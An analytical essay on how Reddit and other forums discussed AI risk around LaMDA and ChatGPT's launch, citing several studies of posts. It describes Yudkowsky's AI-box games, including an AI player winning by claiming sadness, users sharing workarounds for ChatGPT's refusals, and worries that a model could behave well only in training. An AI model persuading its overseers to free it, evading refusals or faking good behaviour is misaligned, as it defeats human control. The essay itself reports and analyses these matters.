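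The longest exchange began when the lone defender said that nobody knows how consciousness arises. Nobody can explain exactly what millions of artificial neurons do either, the defender argued, so people should leave open the possibility that LaMDA was conscious. An opponent asked how ignorance about a machine's workings could make it a better candidate for consciousness, and added that being unable to track a particular electron doesn't make electrons sentient. The defender replied that the argument was only that LaMDA might be conscious, and mentioned the philosophical view that even rocks have some consciousness. The opponent answered that, in that case, the argument supported consciousness in LaMDA no more than in a rock.

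The reply defeats the argument from ignorance. To set LaMDA apart from a rock, the defender needed to show that it resembled things known to be conscious, and eventually suggested that it might be conscious in a way somewhat like a human brain. That is the right kind of reason, but the resemblance between an artificial network and a brain is loose, and LaMDA's conversation sounded human because it was trained on human text. "We can't rule it out" is also compatible with a chance of one in five or one in a million, and the two users never discussed which.

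Someone else joked about the "Chinese Room", a 1980 thought experiment in which a program handles Chinese symbols well enough to pass for a speaker but understands nothing. The joke was that philosophers had changed their minds now that such a machine existed in English, and had decided that sentience was only symbol manipulation. Another user got the reply "It's a joke, genius" after objecting that philosophers had disputed the argument from the start.

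The last commenter, by contrast, would treat a chatbot exactly as before if it became sentient but still wanted only to hold sensible conversations. In 2026 AI companies were still arguing about whether a model's welfare deserves any protection.

Opinion seems to have been more divided on r/slatestarcodex, but the only easily readable account of its LaMDA thread comes from r/SneerClub. One SneerClub user linked to the thread and said that the "takes are all over the place". Another reported that a few people had sided with Lemoine, and that someone had worried that a Christian movement against AGI would let China build it first. These are hostile paraphrases of selected comments, so they don't show how many people held either view.

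### A persuasive chatbot and present harms

The title of the r/SneerClub thread refers to an old argument about keeping a dangerous AI in a "box", cut off from the world except for a text channel. Yudkowsky had played games in which he acted as the AI and tried to persuade another person to let it out. He reported winning some, but kept his methods secret. r/SneerClub users had long mocked this, and several in the thread suspected that he had cheated or made it up. The poster joked about being less sceptical now, since the AI would only have to convince AI researchers and engineers.

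Several users took the joke half seriously. One wrote that fear might be warranted if the people running the laboratories thought like rationalists. Another proposed giving some authority to stubborn jocks who would dismiss an AI's pleas as "weird nerd shit". Others linked to games that Yudkowsky's readers had played and described in detail. The AI player won one game by saying that being in the box made it very sad, and lost another after failing to predict lottery numbers.

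They had unintentionally come close to an argument Yudkowsky made six days earlier in *AGI Ruin*, that boxing could work only on relatively weak systems because "the human operators are not secure systems". Lemoine is better evidence for this than the games are, since he risked his job. But LaMDA doesn't seem to have been trying to escape, so the episode shows how easily a chatbot can move a person rather than how well an AI can scheme.

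Lemoine was also only one person. The executives who examined his claim rejected it, and when he wrote to a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient, nobody answered. Sceptical colleagues are real protection if several people have to agree to release a system, but not if one employee can release it alone.

Other users drew the opposite lesson, that attention should go to the problems of existing AI. A commenter near the top of the thread quoted a philosopher on Twitter who had been called negligent for discussing current problems in AI without mentioning superintelligence. The philosopher answered that such "sci-fi issues" fed a general panic and led people to neglect actual risks, while existing systems already raised questions of ethics and social justice.

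This is partly a claim that time spent on superintelligence takes attention away from present harms. The quoted posts gave no evidence for it, and a story about a talking machine could just as easily bring readers to both subjects. But the LaMDA affair did involve a present harm unrelated to superintelligence. Margaret Mitchell, who used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, had warned in a paper that people would see minds in language models. She told Tiku she was worried about what this illusion would do to people as it became more convincing. Google had also warned, in its paper on LaMDA that January, that people might share personal thoughts with chatbots that seemed human, even when they knew they were talking to a machine.

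## What did Reddit say about risk in the first weeks of ChatGPT?

In June, nearly everyone outside Google had to judge LaMDA from an edited transcript. When ChatGPT came out on 30 November, the public could question a similar system for free. The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), and OpenAI was still only testing a paid version in February. UBS also estimated about 13 million daily visitors in January, more than double December's level, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT sets record for fastest growing user base* (2023).

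The subreddit r/ChatGPT opened on 1 December. By March 2023 it had 539,000 members, according to *ChatGPT, a Friend or Foe for Education?* (Emdad, Ravuri and colleagues, 2023), an average of roughly 5,000 new members a day. Threads from its first weeks are hard to find now. Most of the evidence comes from studies of large sets of posts, which usually combine December with later months.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to find recurring topics and a language model to decide which posts touched on each. About half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before, so the figures reflect a changing crowd more than a few regulars. The researchers treated December 2022 as a settling-in period and left it out of their trends. Their figures for January 2023 are therefore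 the closest they offer to the launch:

| Topic | Share of r/ChatGPT posts |
|---|---|
| Censorship or content rules | 5.9% |
| Predictions about future AI | 5.6% |
| Education or studying | 5.1% |
| Effects on society, risks and controversies | 4.5% |
| Collapse of society or existential threats | 1.9% |
| False or made-up information | 1.7% |
| AI consciousness or sentience | 1.5% |
| Detecting AI text in students' work | 1.4% |

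A post can count under more than one topic.

For *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) searched Reddit for AI-related keywords and collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, written between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. A fifth of the comments came from r/singularity, which had over 955,000 members by mid-2023. Another 853 came from r/ChatGPT and 665 from r/slatestarcodex.

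December makes up only 31 of the 191 days in this sample. Several of the comments Qi and colleagues quote mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Their results describe the first half-year of ChatGPT and may be a poor guide to its first month.

### Jobs and study

Emdad and colleagues studied what r/ChatGPT users thought about ChatGPT in education. They started with the subreddit's top 1,000 posts from 1 December to 15 March and kept 247. Software that scores the emotional tone of words rated 136 of their titles neutral, 69 positive and 42 negative.

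The researchers also used keywords to classify 38 posts as describing ChatGPT as useful and 33 as describing it as harmful or useless. The favourable posts drew about twice as many reactions on average, but reactions varied so much from post to post that the difference could easily be due to chance. Some posts may also have been misclassified. "Learning" counted as favourable and "ban" as unfavourable, so a post criticising a school's ban on ChatGPT could be classified as unfavourable. These counts are much too weak to support Emdad and colleagues' conclusion that educators should treat ChatGPT as a great benefit.

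Qi and colleagues' software assigned only 581 comments, or 1.7%, to job automation, and more of them were negative than positive. The topic got more attention in general forums such as r/Futurology, and in r/wallstreetbets, a community of amateur investors, than in technical forums.

One commenter dismissed the prediction that companies would soon run on "a skeleton crew", saying that people had predicted the same about every disruptive technology. The commenter expected workers to move into managing AI, and thought that if all the existing jobs disappeared, people would invent more. History supports this for machines that leave some tasks to people, but it is less reassuring about AGI, which could do most of the new jobs too.

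### Confident errors and refusals

In December, moderators of r/AskHistorians, a forum known for detailed answers, noticed posts that seemed to come from an AI, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Moderators Brace for a ChatGPT Spam Apocalypse*. Sarah Gilbert, one of the moderators, said the posts were easy to spot because they lacked depth and often contained false information. Language models produce likely text, which can be false. Moderators only know about the posts they spot, and they can also accuse the wrong person, as r/Art's moderators did when they banned Ben Moran that month.

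Programmers had the same trouble outside Reddit. By 5 December the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow had banned AI-generated answers because so many looked right but were wrong. *Stack Overflow temporarily bans AI-generated answers* (2022), a discussion on the site MetaFilter, noted that Stack Overflow users earn points for well-received answers, which can help them find jobs. That gave people a reason to post answers they hadn't checked. Programmers can at least test code by running it, whereas someone reading about medieval taxation usually has to trust the person who wrote the answer.

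A commenter under the LessWrong post *ChatGPT's misalignment isn't what you think* reported that users of the forum 4chan were using ChatGPT to write deliberately divisive posts to trick people on Reddit. The commenter also shared a vision in which automated propaganda had ruined the open internet by 2035.

The effect over the first six months seems to have been modest. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares 26 subreddits where people ask for information with 90 hobby subreddits of similar size. The share of AI-written posts rose only two to three percentage points more in the first group. This comparison doesn't rule out a rise in AI-written posts that affected both groups equally.

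Users on r/ChatGPT discussed ChatGPT's restrictions more than its mistakes. They complained about refusals and shared ways to get around them, and posts about these workarounds peaked in March 2023. In January, about three times as many posts were about censorship or content rules as about existential threats or the collapse of society. Many of these users, like those on r/AnimeResearch who had wanted an uncensored image model, probably worried more that safety measures were too strict than that they were too weak.

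### Consciousness and loss of control

Qi and colleagues identified 232 topics, the largest of which was the consciousness and intelligence of AI, with 1,488 comments (4.4%). One user told another, who seemed to think self-aware AI already existed, that people had not built it "(yet)" and that the term was hard to define. Dai and colleagues found that only 1.5% of January's posts on r/ChatGPT discussed consciousness or sentience. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger one includes comments about intelligence and draws heavily on r/singularity, where such questions are a main interest.

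Loss of control was a minority subject on r/ChatGPT, but unlike in the creative subreddits, existential threats and the collapse of society together formed a recognisable topic there by January. The topic's label doesn't show what the 1.9% of posts under it argued, and they could have included expressions of fear, jokes and stories about killer robots. The topic didn't keep growing as ChatGPT spread, and its share was 1.3% in April 2025.

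In Qi and colleagues' wider sample, none of the ten largest topics was specifically about extinction. The closest topic, AGI and OpenAI's GPT models, had 701 comments, more of them positive than negative.

The difference between December and January is easier to see on Twitter. For *ChatGPT* (2023), Leiter, Zhang and colleagues collected 334,808 tweets with the ChatGPT hashtag, posted between 30 November and 9 February. Software classed about 70% as emotionally neutral and 17.6% as joyful. Fear, anger, sadness and disgust together made up 2.7%.

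The researchers then read 20 of the tweets labelled as fearful, five from just after the launch and five from just after each of three updates. Nine described ChatGPT as scary because it was so capable. Eight raised specific concerns, such as false information, lost jobs and unethical use, and seven of these came after the second or third update, in January. This suggests the first alarm was mostly astonishment and people later worked out what to worry about. Twenty tweets is a very small sample, though, and Reddit may have differed.

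### Why unhappy posts are not evidence of fear

Several studies measure sentiment, meaning whether a piece of text is positive, neutral or negative. A text can easily express negative sentiment without concern about AI risk, or the reverse.

Qi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT, label the comments. It achieved an F1 score of 0.7 on 200 comments that two researchers had labelled by hand. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Five of the ten largest topics had more negative comments than positive ones: consciousness, OpenAI and the AI industry, the training of language models, art, and job automation. Comments about games, prompts, GPT models, AGI and AI's effect on society leaned positive.

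In one of the negative comments that Qi and colleagues quote, a user argued that GPT-4 only rearranges words without understanding them, and called AI "just another marketing buzzword". That user probably doesn't fear that AI will take over the world. Someone who did might write with delight about the ChatGPT abilities that made the danger seem real, or discuss a 10% chance of extinction in neutral prose. Qi and colleagues found that r/slatestarcodex leaned negative and r/singularity positive. This could mean that r/slatestarcodex worried more about AI, or only that its members like to point out flaws.

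The largest of these studies has the same problem. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They found the subreddits by searching for the names of AI companies and products, which is unlikely to turn up a forum like r/ControlProblem. For posts that mentioned a single AI system, they used a language model to classify the attitude towards it. The model's F1 score was 0.82 on 150 posts that people had labelled.

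In late 2022, about 45% of posts about OpenAI were neutral and 27% negative. By late 2025, 33% were neutral and 46% negative. The late-2022 figures are closer in time to ChatGPT's launch than Qi and colleagues' pooled results, although they may include posts from just before it.

But Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured what people thought of a product, and people can be angry about a change to a product without wanting less AI. In August 2025, for example, posts turned sharply negative when OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users complained that their writing and coding routines had broken, and some felt they had lost a companion.

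On Twitter, Leiter and colleagues classed 30% of tweets as positive, 52% as neutral and 18% as negative. Starting in January, average sentiment fell slightly, from about 1.15 to 1.10 on a scale of 0 (negative) to 2 (positive). The share of negative tweets stayed stable while neutral tweets replaced positive ones, so the novelty may have been wearing off. The Twitter and Reddit studies used different classifiers and collected posts differently, so the lower negative share on Twitter doesn't show that tweets were more positive than Reddit posts.

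### Did ChatGPT show that OpenAI could not control its AI?

In an essay that December, Scott Alexander argued that OpenAI had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from saying certain things, had used some of the best methods available, and had failed. He thought this failure was why the attempts to get round ChatGPT's refusals mattered, though few of the people making them had it in mind. OpenAI's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn better ratings.

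He saw three problems with it. The first was that it removes failures slowly. Redwood Research, an alignment group, had needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the rate at which a story-writing model produced violence. If every further 6,000 halved the rate again, a total of 30,000 would reduce it to about 1/32 of its original level, and no number would bring it to zero. If 13 million daily visitors each asked one question, a failure rate of one in a million would still produce about 13 failures a day.

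The second problem is that raters want answers to be helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims can conflict. If the model lacks the information to answer a question, raters who like clear answers may reward an invented one. Finally, Alexander shared Yudkowsky's worry that a more capable system might behave well only during training, though he granted that ChatGPT was far too limited to do this. He hoped that the first serious failures would be small enough to make companies change course, which puts him nearer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky.

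r/slatestarcodex was the natural place on Reddit to argue about the essay, but no thread about it is easy to find. The replies that survive come from outside Reddit. One commenter under the essay asked what was wrong with a chatbot making racist remarks if the aim was to talk like a person, since plenty of people make them. A reply to *ChatGPT's misalignment isn't what you think* helps to answer this by separating what is good for humanity, what OpenAI tried to do and what it managed to do. The commenter called the gap between the last two an alignment failure, and the gap between the first two ordinary organisational stupidity. On this view, someone who thinks OpenAI's rules were silly should still be interested that it couldn't enforce them.

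Another commenter thought OpenAI could have enforced them by removing the unwanted material from the training data, but had found it cheaper to train on everything and correct the output afterwards. Filtering would probably have helped with some offensive or dangerous answers. But it can also remove far more than intended, as may have happened with anime in DALL-E 2, and it would do little about invented facts, which need not appear in the data.

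The sceptics had a stronger argument when they pointed out that ChatGPT showed no sign of wanting anything. The argument for extinction requires an AI that pursues a goal of its own, and a rude answer shows only that training did not reliably produce the behaviour OpenAI intended. How much we can learn about AGI from ChatGPT's failures therefore depends on whether weak and strong systems fail in similar ways, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about in June.

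One commenter thought an AI could be dangerous even without goals of its own. A person with a rifle can kill many people, the commenter argued, and a person who knows how to make a virus could kill millions, but most people with such intentions lack the skill. A sufficiently capable and obedient AI could supply it. If that is right, the refusals that irritated r/ChatGPT users would matter more as the models improved.
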